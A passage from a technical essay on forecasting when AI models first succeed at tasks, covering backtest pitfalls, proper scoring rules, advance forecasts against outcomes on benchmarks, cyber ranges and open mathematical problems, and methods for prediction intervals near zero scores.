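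The restriction also leaves very few points. If the 38 models are split into groups of 10, 10, 9 and 9, the last three groups contain 28 models and 168 scores. Going by the rounded scores in the paper, only 16 of those scores set a new record, and they come from eight models. Four of the records are on MMLU-Pro and none are on MUSR, where no later model beat a DeepSeek model from January 2024. Ties also count as frontier results and would add a few points. Since the groups are defined by date, some of the test periods last only about two months.

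With so few points, predicting that the best score will stay where it was at the cutoff does about as well as the best of the six methods. This forecast has an error of roughly 0.06 to 0.11 on the date frontier, depending on how one counts ties and averages the errors, and the best method's error falls in the middle of that range. Pimpale and colleagues did not report this comparison. The backtest alone is weak evidence that their method improves on assuming no change.

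The backtest also did not cover first successes. The closest case is the hardest MATH problems, on which the ten earliest models scored 1% to 7%, before Llama 3 70B reached 25% and Qwen2 72B reached 38%. Qwen2.5 72B, released a few months later, scored 1%, probably because the scoring rejected the format of its answers. A test on frontier models excludes this result, but a forecaster who saw only that 1% could easily have concluded that the model couldn't solve the problems.

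### How a backtest can flatter a method

The choice of tasks can make a poor method look excellent. Suppose a method always predicts that models will first succeed within the next tenfold increase in compute. If tested on five tasks where that happened, it would be right every time. If the test also included fifteen tasks on which larger models still failed, it would be right on only five of the twenty. Snell et al. and van Adrichem et al. both left out such tasks, so neither study measured false alarms.

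False alarms do occur in backtests where they are possible. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) trained models to predict BIG-Bench scores. These models often predicted scores that were too high, and in several cases they predicted emergence that did not happen. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to continue the score curves of training runs, and the models predicted gains on flat stretches where none occurred.

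Predicting the onset is much easier when the fit includes even a few models that are already past it, and these models can be hard to identify at the time. On GSM8K, three of the small checkpoints that Snell and colleagues used had already passed the onset, which they later estimated with the help of larger models. All three scored below 3%, so a forecaster without the larger models would have counted them as failures. Snell and colleagues could still predict the onset successfully after removing these three checkpoints.

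Information from after the cutoff can also enter a backtest through the way researchers test old models. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models with the same simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. This makes the models easier to compare, but it gives old ones help that may not have existed when they came out. Their data list a March 2022 release date for a version of GPT-3.5 that solves 5% of SWE-bench Verified, although both that version and the benchmark came out in 2024. A backtest with a 2023 cutoff would therefore include a success that nobody could have observed by then.

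Preparing the data can leak information too. If researchers calculate principal components from all the models, including the hidden ones, the components will partly reflect which benchmarks separate the hidden models. Ruan and colleagues avoided this by fitting every such step to the training models alone. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of PC-1 when they tested PC-1 as a measure of ability. Leakage is harder to prevent with Elo ratings, because a model's rating depends on the other models in the pool. The published data give one rating per model, but a forecaster at an early cutoff would have seen different ratings.

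Trying many methods and reporting the best one makes that method's error look lower than it will be on new data. This problem is called backtest overfitting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites finance research on it and on survivorship bias, in which the average fund looks better because failed funds drop out of the records. When researchers drop a benchmark because every model fails it, a forecasting method's record looks better in a similar way.

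### Scoring forecasts of a first success

A forecast can have a lower average error than its rivals and still miss the only event of interest. Suppose six new models each have twice the training compute of the one before, and only the last succeeds at a task. One forecaster always predicts a success rate of zero, and another predicts a gradual rise. The first can have the lower average error because that forecast is right for five of the six models.

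| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| "Still zero" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradual rise | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Chance of a score above zero, according to the second forecaster | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The "still zero" forecast has an average error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the gradual-rise forecast, and it also does better when the errors are squared. But anyone who relied on "still zero" would have been unprepared for model 6, while the gradual-rise forecast gave warning one model early.

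In a better test, forecasters state the probability that each model will score above zero, and their forecasts are graded with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The logarithmic score averages −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

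| Forecast | Average error (points) | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Still zero", with 0% chance of success | 1.3 | 0.167 | infinite |
| 10% chance of success for every model | n/a | 0.143 | 0.47 |
| Gradual rise | 2.8 | 0.065 | 0.24 |

The logarithmic score is well suited to safety decisions because it heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A single task is not enough to rank forecasters, since the one with the better score may have been lucky. Even a large set of tasks may contain few independent events, because one much stronger model can be the first to succeed at many of them.

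The researchers must also fix in advance what counts as "above zero". A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 1,000. If the number of attempts isn't fixed, running more of them could turn a correct forecast into a wrong one.

#### Errors in the predicted onset

Forecasts of when models will first succeed need a different score. A natural choice is

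onset error = log₁₀(predicted compute) − log₁₀(actual compute)

An error of 0.3 means the forecast was too high by a factor of two, and an error of 1 means it was too high by a factor of ten. A positive error means models succeeded earlier than predicted, which is the more dangerous kind of error. If the second forecaster's predicted onset is the first model to which it gives at least an even chance of success, that onset is model 5 and the error is −0.3.

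The exact onset is rarely known. It lies somewhere between the largest model that failed and the smallest that succeeded, so if models are spaced tenfold apart, a prediction anywhere in that tenfold gap should count as correct. If every held-out model fails, the onset lies beyond the largest of them. A prediction within the tested range is then a false alarm, and a prediction beyond it cannot be checked until larger models are tested.

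A useful score should also record how much warning the forecast gave. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Howe predicted when each would learn to continue repeated sequences from when it formed an attention head that attends to the previous token, a step towards that ability. The forecast ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so Howe calls it a nowcast rather than a forecast.

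#### Naive baselines

Any method should beat baselines that require no theory. The simplest baseline repeats the last score, which is zero when all earlier models have failed. For forecasts of the probability that the next model will succeed, a suitable baseline is the share of earlier cases in which the next model was the first to succeed at a task. For forecasts of the compute at which models first succeed, a baseline could multiply the largest failing model's compute by a fixed factor estimated from other tasks.

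In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, no forecaster reliably beat the baseline of repeating the last value across the eight main data sources. When they saw only the curve, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 scored −0.05 on a scale where zero means no improvement over that baseline, although the uncertainty ranges for both included zero.

The extra modelling sometimes helps. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) predicted later scores from early ones in four categories of task. In three of them, a method that used the models' general abilities was more accurate than repeating the last score. On model development, for example, its error was 3.8 points instead of 6.2. On system optimisation it did worse, with an error of 3.5 points instead of 1.7. Zhang and colleagues used a sigmoid to estimate a boundary on the best scores. On later models it missed its intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points,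 compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. Compute improved the forecast, but reporting the 2.2 without the constant's result would have made the improvement look larger than it was.

### Gaps in the public record

A good scoring rule can't make up for missing data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa wanted to relate training compute to the 50% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

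Only seven of the 62 systems had both a training compute figure and a METR time horizon. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. A backtest of the relationship between the two would have only seven points to split between fitting and testing. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because they depend on which developers disclose their compute.

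Benchmarks also get revised, and a forecaster who joined results from two versions without adjustment could mistake the change of test for faster progress. Seven systems had time horizons from both METR's original test and its revised version. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so two models whose horizons differed tenfold on the old version would differ about sixteenfold on the new one.

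Even the size of the adjustment can depend on the scale. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 with scores in logits and 1.31 with scores in percentages. This matters a great deal near the floor, where a small change in percentage points can be a large change in logits. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

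The record also depends heavily on one source, since METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results. Costa's sample is not a complete list, so these shares may not hold for all AI systems. The audit recommends that forecasters freeze their backtest procedure before scoring it, either with proper scoring rules or by how often its intervals contain the result.

### Backtests in which every fitted model fails

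Few published backtests come close to meeting the strict condition.

| Backtest | Were all the fitted models at the floor on the target task? |
|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Yes on three benchmarks, and nearly on GSM8K |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi up to 10²⁰ FLOP | Nearly, with scores of 0.5% to 2% on GSM8K |
| Marin Community's Delphi forecast | No, because the second curve used successful outside models |
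| Hu and colleagues' repeated attempts | No, because the fit used success rates above zero |
| Ruan and colleagues | No |
| Pimpale and colleagues | No |
| Howe | No, because calibrating the forecast required runs with known onsets |

Snell and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored above the floor, as did van Adrichem and colleagues' models when given hints. These scores are compatible with the condition because a forecaster could obtain them before any model succeeded at the original task.

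Only Snell and colleagues used models that still failed a task to predict when success would first appear, and their predictions extended only to models trained with up to about four times as much compute. Their backtest measures whether the method can predict when success will come, but not whether it can identify a task that the next model will still fail.

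## Forecasts made in advance and the first successes that followed

Forecasters who publish a prediction before the outcome is known can't tune their method to fit the result or drop the tasks where the method fails. OpenAI's registered forecast of GPT-4's programming scores proved accurate, but only on problems that smaller models already solved occasionally. Most other advance forecasts also concern benchmarks on which some model had scored above zero. Few numerical forecasts exist for tasks that every model had failed. Often one can only work out what an existing trend would have implied.

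### Benchmarks with scores already above zero

Pimpale and colleagues used their Elo method in early 2025 to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. Their low forecasts assumed a simple scaffold with little tuning, and their high forecasts followed the best publicly reported scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple scaffold but 62% in the best public one.

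Around the same time, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about what scores would be at the end of 2025. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results.

Both sets of forecasts covered RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. The survey also covered OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Some of the starting scores rose when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the table gives the scores from before and after the announcement.

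| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 54% low, 87% high | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 55% low, 66% high | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 low | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | n/a | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | n/a | 40% | 40.7% |

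On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey median missed by 10 points on average. A forecast that scores would not change after o3 would have missed by 30 points. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, assuming no change did about as well as their best method, so the real forecasts are better evidence than the backtest that forecasting these benchmarks is worthwhile.

Every forecast that missed by more than ten points was too low. Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast was 16 points too low on Cybench, and the survey median was 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low, because they fitted their curves almost entirely to models made before reasoning models became common. Their low forecasts are harder to grade because the best public scores come from more carefully tuned agents. This affects RE-Bench most, since they made no high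 forecast for it. The RE-Bench outcome also covers only five of the seven problems.

They forecast dates as well as scores. Their central estimate for when an agent would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An agent had passed the baseline by the end of 2025, about a year before the central estimate. That date falls inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so most plausible dates would have too.

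#### Why the survey missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

Epoch AI looked for explanations in the few dozen rationales that respondents wrote. Some respondents had judged the tasks to be hard without extending the existing trend on Cybench. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores might bring more scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. The same problem affects forecasts of any dangerous ability that rely only on published scores.

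On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were 6 or 7 points too high. Several respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and predicted a score close to 90%. Pimpale and colleagues' sigmoid had a ceiling of 100%. The practical ceiling may be lower, since the models in Epoch AI's own tests had solved only 87% of the problems between them. But Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems alone held scores to about 80%, and says the miss may have been due to chance.

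The survey's median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was good, but it is weak evidence that people can forecast progress on a benchmark while models still score near zero. It looks like the survey's most impressive forecast because the best score before o3 was only 2%, and no curve fitted to FrontierMath scores could have produced the median at that point, as the slope was unknown. However, o3 scored 24% before everyone had answered, and respondents who had seen that result had a much easier question.

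#### Yes-or-no thresholds

The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models, which is closer to asking about a first success. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could grade that forecast.

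The same forecasters did well on benchmark scores, but their three median forecasts of whether a threshold would be crossed have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to rank forecasters, and a company's rating depends on its judgement as well as on test results. On the question they got most wrong, many had argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct. But they failed to anticipate that models would meet the threshold the other way, by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

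### FrontierMath from 40% to 94%

Forecasts made later in 2025 for the end of 2026 were less accurate. Todd (2026) graded 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

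The FrontierMath figures don't all refer to the same version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a new version came out on 12 June 2026 that corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five, leaving 295. The 2025 forecasts and scores therefore refer to the old version. Todd does not say which version the 94% refers to, but it is very probably the new one, since the old one contained so many errors.

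The change does not explain why the forecast of 32% was so far below 94%. Suppose that models could not earn credit on any of the 128 faulty problems in the old version. A score of 32% would then mean 96 correct answers out of the 172 sound problems, or 56%. If models did equally well on the corrected problems, they would score 56% on the new version, still far below 94%.

The change does matter for judging a fitted trend. Two lines, both drawn in logits at the end of 2025, show how much depended on the starting point:

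| Starting score, late 2024 | Score at end of 2025 | Trend's forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 40.7% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 40.7% | 55% |

We can't tell from the outcome which line was better. The steeper one looks much more accurate, but under the same extreme assumption about the faulty problems, 55% on the old version would correspond to 96% on the new one. A forecaster could have justified almost any answer between 55% and 91% by choosing which of two scores from the same few weeks to start from.

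Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. In logits, these rises are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. Steady progress therefore tends to look small when low scores are compared in percentage points.

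#### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on past questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded predictions from an older contest, made by 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the groups may not have been equally accurate on AI.

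Some forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included many numerical predictions on the way to very powerful AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on these measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July 2026 update raised the figure to about 75%. Both had helped write the scenario and had expected very fast progress from the start. The underestimates elsewhere therefore can't be explained by a general rule that AI always beats forecasts.

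### A cyber range that no model had finished

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must work through from start to finish. Until 2026 no model had completed one of them, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The same version completed the other range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

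Only Cooling Tower went from no successes to a first success. AISI published no forecast of when that would happen. The closest thing to a prediction is its trend in time horizons, which it estimates with METR's method on a separate set of shorter tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the horizon doubled about every eight months, and called this figure an upper bound. In February 2026, AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

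To see how wide, start from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. AISI estimated that it could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Reaching eight hours from there takes almost five doublings, so a trend through this one result gives the following dates:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Date of an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | December 2028 |
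| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | August 2027 |

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt. Both forecast dates were therefore clearly too late, though nobody can say precisely how far ahead of the trend the model was, because there were only six tasks and AISI timed human experts on only a few of them.

The February trend had looked stable. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so no one model was responsible for the estimate. AISI's reading of METR's results for software tasks gave a similar 4.2 months. Neither check could establish whether the next models would follow the trend, and AISI itself wrote that the fitted curve "is not a future prediction".

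#### From the trend to the range

Even a correct trend in time horizons would not have given a date for Cooling Tower. AISI leaves the ranges out of the trend because it has only two of them and they are more complex than the shorter tasks. It also allowed up to 100 million tokens on a range, compared with 2.5 million on each shorter task, and it expects performance would keep improving beyond 100 million. On one of the six long tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt only after AISI removed the 2.5 million token limit.

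Counting steps would have been misleading too. The Last Ones has 32 steps, while Cooling Tower has seven according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If all steps were equally hard, models should have completed the seven-step range first. They completed it second, so its steps must have been harder or needed something that models lacked.

AISI also records how many steps of The Last Ones a model completes on average, which gives forecasters a score that can rise before any run succeeds. But the average doesn't determine the chance of finishing, so forecasters need to know where each run stopped. A model that averages 16 steps may get stuck at step 16 every time, or it may finish half its runs and fail at the first step in the others.

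A record of zero may also have made success look further away than it was. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even ten failures by the earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview at Cooling Tower would not rule out that the two versions were equally good. If they were, three successes in twenty attempts would all fall to the later version by chance about one time in ten. The improvement was probably real, because the later version did much better in AISI's tests generally, but ten attempts per version are too few to establish it from Cooling Tower alone.

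The first success came from a new version of an existing model. AISI points out that such updates can noticeably change its estimates without a new model release. A forecaster who asks only which named model will succeed first could overlook such an update, and a developer who tested the earlier version could not assume that the result still applied.

### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem has no earlier scores to extrapolate from, because every human and every model that tried it failed. In 2026 AI began to solve such problems in large numbers. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

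The only trend available for these problems was how quickly mathematicians had solved similar ones. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after they are proposed. At that rate, about a third of one problem out of 100 would be resolved in six months. The actual count was roughly 90 times as high. AI Impacts drew its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns of several biases, but no plausible correction for them would close the gap.

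More recent counts would not have helped much. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier and their solutions were only rediscovered in this period, so a line fitted to the monthly changes would have partly measured how fast people were searching old papers.

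#### What people predicted

Almost everyone expected AI to take far longer to solve famous math problems than it did. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. The list has seven problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

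A later and better-informed group came closer, but still expected success too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel's summary, LEAP (2025), shows that 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. Spread evenly over the years, that 60% is about 4% a year, yet the Riemann hypothesis was solved little more than a year after they answered. Todd did no better, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a prize problem by December 2027.

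These forecasters had ample evidence about models' general mathematical ability, since FrontierMath scores had been rising for months. But they didn't know how performance on problems with known answers related to performance on open problems. Todd had expected a wide gap between the two, reasoning that open problems need new ideas, but a model solved a prize problem within about a year of the best FrontierMath score reaching 40%. Nobody could have measured that delay beforehand, since that was possible only after a model had solved an open problem.

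The errors on open problems were not all in the same direction. Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* asked how many problems on Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems would be shown as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters together gave a 63% chance of one or fewer, which was correct, a 29% chance of exactly two and an 8% chance of more than two. The 37% they put on wrong answers was therefore all on faster progress than occurred.

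Part of the difficulty is defining a solution. Epoch AI counts a problem on that list as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It declined to count one solution because its authors said they could not clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. Substantial assistance from AI also counted under the expert panel's question, so the same work could be a first success by the panel's standard but not by Epoch AI's.

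#### How many problems AI failed

Lists of solved problems usually leave out the failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. A release by OpenAI in October 2026 is an exception. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

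A forecast based on the 45% success rate in OpenAI's previous announcement would have been 1,800 results from 4,000 problems, far more than the actual number. The model may have had less computing time for each problem than before, since the average result in October took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. A success rate on open problems, like one on a benchmark, can be applied to new problems only if the effort and the choice of problems stay the same.

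Predicting that a model will solve some problems is also much easier than predicting which ones. A model with a 6% chance on each of 4,000 unrelated problems would almost certainly solve more than 200 of them, but a prediction that it would solve a particular one, picked at random, would be wrong about 16 times out of 17. A regulator concerned with one specific ability has to make the second, harder kind of prediction.

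A new benchmark could produce a better record. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs. Because the list and the budget are set beforehand, forecasters can give each problem a probability and later count both the first successes they predicted and their false alarms.

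## Prediction intervals near the floor

A forecaster who gives each open problem a probability has already stated how uncertain the forecast is. Forecasts of scores and onsets usually come with a range instead. Such a range can mean several different things, and near the floor it differs enormously depending on which is meant.

### Four ranges from the same scores

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that models trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP solve 0, 3 and 20 problems out of 100. Someone who fits a logistic curve to these scores could quote any of the following rough 95% ranges.

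| Range | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Success-rate bound | How often does the largest tested model succeed? | 13% to 29% |
| Curve band | How high is the curve at 10²⁴ FLOP? | 31% to 90% |
| Prediction interval | What will one new model score at 10²⁴ FLOP? | 10% to 97% |
| Onset interval | At what compute does the curve reach a 1% success rate? | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The success-rate bound needs no curve, only the binomial distribution. For s successes in n attempts, the upper limit is the success rate p at which s or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance:

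Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.025, summing over i from 0 to s

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. The lower limit is the success rate at which the chance of s or more successes is 2.5%. With no successes, there is no lower limit to calculate, and assigning the whole 5% to the upper limit gives the zero-success bound from earlier.

The curve band covers only the error in fitting the curve, so it is too narrow to use as a forecast for the next model. A prediction interval also allows for the new model scoring above or below the curve. The prediction interval in the table assumes that models with equal compute differ by about 0.5 logits, because of their data or their random seed, and that the new model is tested on 100 problems. These differences between models also make the slope less certain, since they affect the two models that determine it.

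If all three models had scored 0 out of 100, the success-rate bound of 3% would still be useful. The other three ranges would have almost no limits, because zeros do not determine the slope.

### Ranges for the onset

The bootstrap is a common way to turn a fitted curve into a range. Researchers make many artificial datasets by drawing from the real data with replacement, refit the curve to each, and keep the middle 90% or 95% of the results. If every score is zero, every artificial dataset is identical, so the range has zero width even though the data contain the least information in this case.

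Posterior sampling begins with prior probabilities for the curve's constants θ and updates them:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) · P(θ)

A program draws many values of θ, each with probability proportional to the result, and calculates the onset from each. The method still works when scores are zero, but those scores barely change the probabilities the researcher initially assigned to the slope.

Snell and colleagues could use both methods because their fine-tuned models scored above the floor. The table gives their 90% ranges for the pretraining loss at which prompted models first succeed, where a lower loss means a later onset.

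| Benchmark | Posterior sampling | Bootstrap | True onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.978 to 2.036 | 1.984 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.723 to 1.863 | 1.827 |
| MMLU | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.818 to 1.871 | 1.814 |
| CoLA | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.738 to 1.798 | 1.833 |

Both methods' ranges contain the true onset on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA but miss it on MMLU, where models succeeded after the predicted range, and on CoLA, where they succeeded before it. The misses are small, and the "true" onset is also an estimate, taken from a fitted curve. In a further experiment comparing two mixtures of training text, the posterior ranges contained the onset for both mixtures. The posterior ranges therefore succeeded in four of six cases, which is poor for 90% ranges, but correct ranges would succeed in four or fewer about one time in nine.

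The posterior usually has a sharp peak near the true onset and a longer tail towards later onsets. On GSM8K, half of the probability lies between losses of 1.90 and 1.97, but the range extends down to 1.813. The best single estimate, 2.006, falls just outside the early end of the range. A much later onset is therefore possible under the posterior, but a much earlier one is very unlikely. This asymmetry did not hold on CoLA, so it offers little reassurance.

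The widths also depend on the method. Posterior sampling gave a range more than three times as wide as the bootstrap's on GSM8K, but less than half as wide on CommonsenseQA. The posterior widths call for caution partly because they depend on a setting called the temperature, T. The program drew constants with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), where the loss is the squared error of the fit, so T acts as an assumption about how noisy the scores are. Sampling was extremely unstable until the researchers tuned T. They tried seven values, each a tenth of the one before, and kept the largest for which the posterior peaked at the best fit. Near a well-behaved peak, a tenfold change in T changes the width of the range about threefold.

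For the APPS programming problems, posterior sampling put the onset between 244 and 509 billion parameters, and the bootstrap put it between 225 and 830 billion. The two ranges look much more alike in terms of loss (1.324 to 1.386 and 1.285 to 1.393), because under the scaling law a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in model size.

### Ranges for the next model's score

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, build prediction intervals by simulation. As in *Sloth*, a family's hidden abilities, together with a model's size and training tokens, determine its expected score μ on each benchmark. The actual score varies around μ according to a beta distribution with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where a larger φ means less variation. To forecast an untested model, they:

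1. Draw the formula's constants from a distribution that reflects the error in estimating them.
2. Draw the family's hidden abilities from their posterior, given the scores of the family's tested models.
3. Draw a score from the resulting beta distribution.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the middle 95% of the scores.

They fitted the method to scores on 12 benchmarks, using data on 285 models, and held out larger models such as Llama 3 70B while keeping smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the real score. That is encouraging for a developer extending a known family, though they give no more precise figure for coverage on real models than "nearly all".

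Cai and colleagues measured exact coverage only in simulations, where they knew the true constants. In these simulations, they tested confidence intervals for the constants, not prediction intervals for scores. Coverage was mostly near the intended 95% but ranged from 53% to 100%. For the constant with the lowest coverage, it fell from 90% with 100 simulated families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. This is probably because more data narrowed the interval around an estimate that was slightly off.

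Most of the width of their prediction intervals comes from the variation of scores around μ, so better estimates of the constants would barely narrow them. Near the floor, the beta distribution is sensibly lopsided. With μ at 1% and φ at 10, the 95% interval runs from practically zero to about 10%. However, the beta density is generally zero or infinite at a score of exactly 0%, so scores of zero cannot be included in the fit without some adjustment.

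#### Learning the limits directly

Quantile regression skips the simulation and trains a model to predict the limits themselves. Hu, Pan and colleagues did this with the neural network that continues the score curves of training runs. For a true score y and a predicted limit q that should exceed a share τ of outcomes, the network minimises the pinball loss:

loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

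With τ = 0.9, the penalty for setting the limit a point too low is nine times the penalty for setting it a point too high, so the best limit is one that scores exceed 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea with τ = 0.98 to draw a boundary above 98% of models.

The range between the network's 10% and 90% limits should contain 80% of later scores. It contained 77.6%, or 74.6% when the network was given past accuracies but no token probabilities. These figures are close to the target, but they pool runs at all levels of accuracy. Suppose that 100 runs are at the floor, that 95 stay there while five rise, and that nothing distinguishes the two groups beforehand. The best 10% and 90% limits are then both at the floor, so the range has zero width. It contains 95% of the outcomes but none of the five first successes.

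#### Limits from past errors

Conformal prediction can add a range to any forecasting method. The forecaster measures the method's errors on cases left out of the fit, finds the error size that 90% of them stay within, and extends the range that far above and below each new forecast. With a small correction for the number of cases, the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could equally well have come anywhere in the sequence.

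Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, apply this to a table of 84 frontier models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23% of the scores are known. They predict the missing scores from the known ones, and train a second model to estimate how risky each prediction is. For a predicted score ŝ with estimated risk r, the interval is

ŝ ± r · q, where q is the 90th percentile of |ŝ − s|/r over past cases with true score s

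Risky predictions therefore get wider intervals. The median width was 27 points for 90% intervals.

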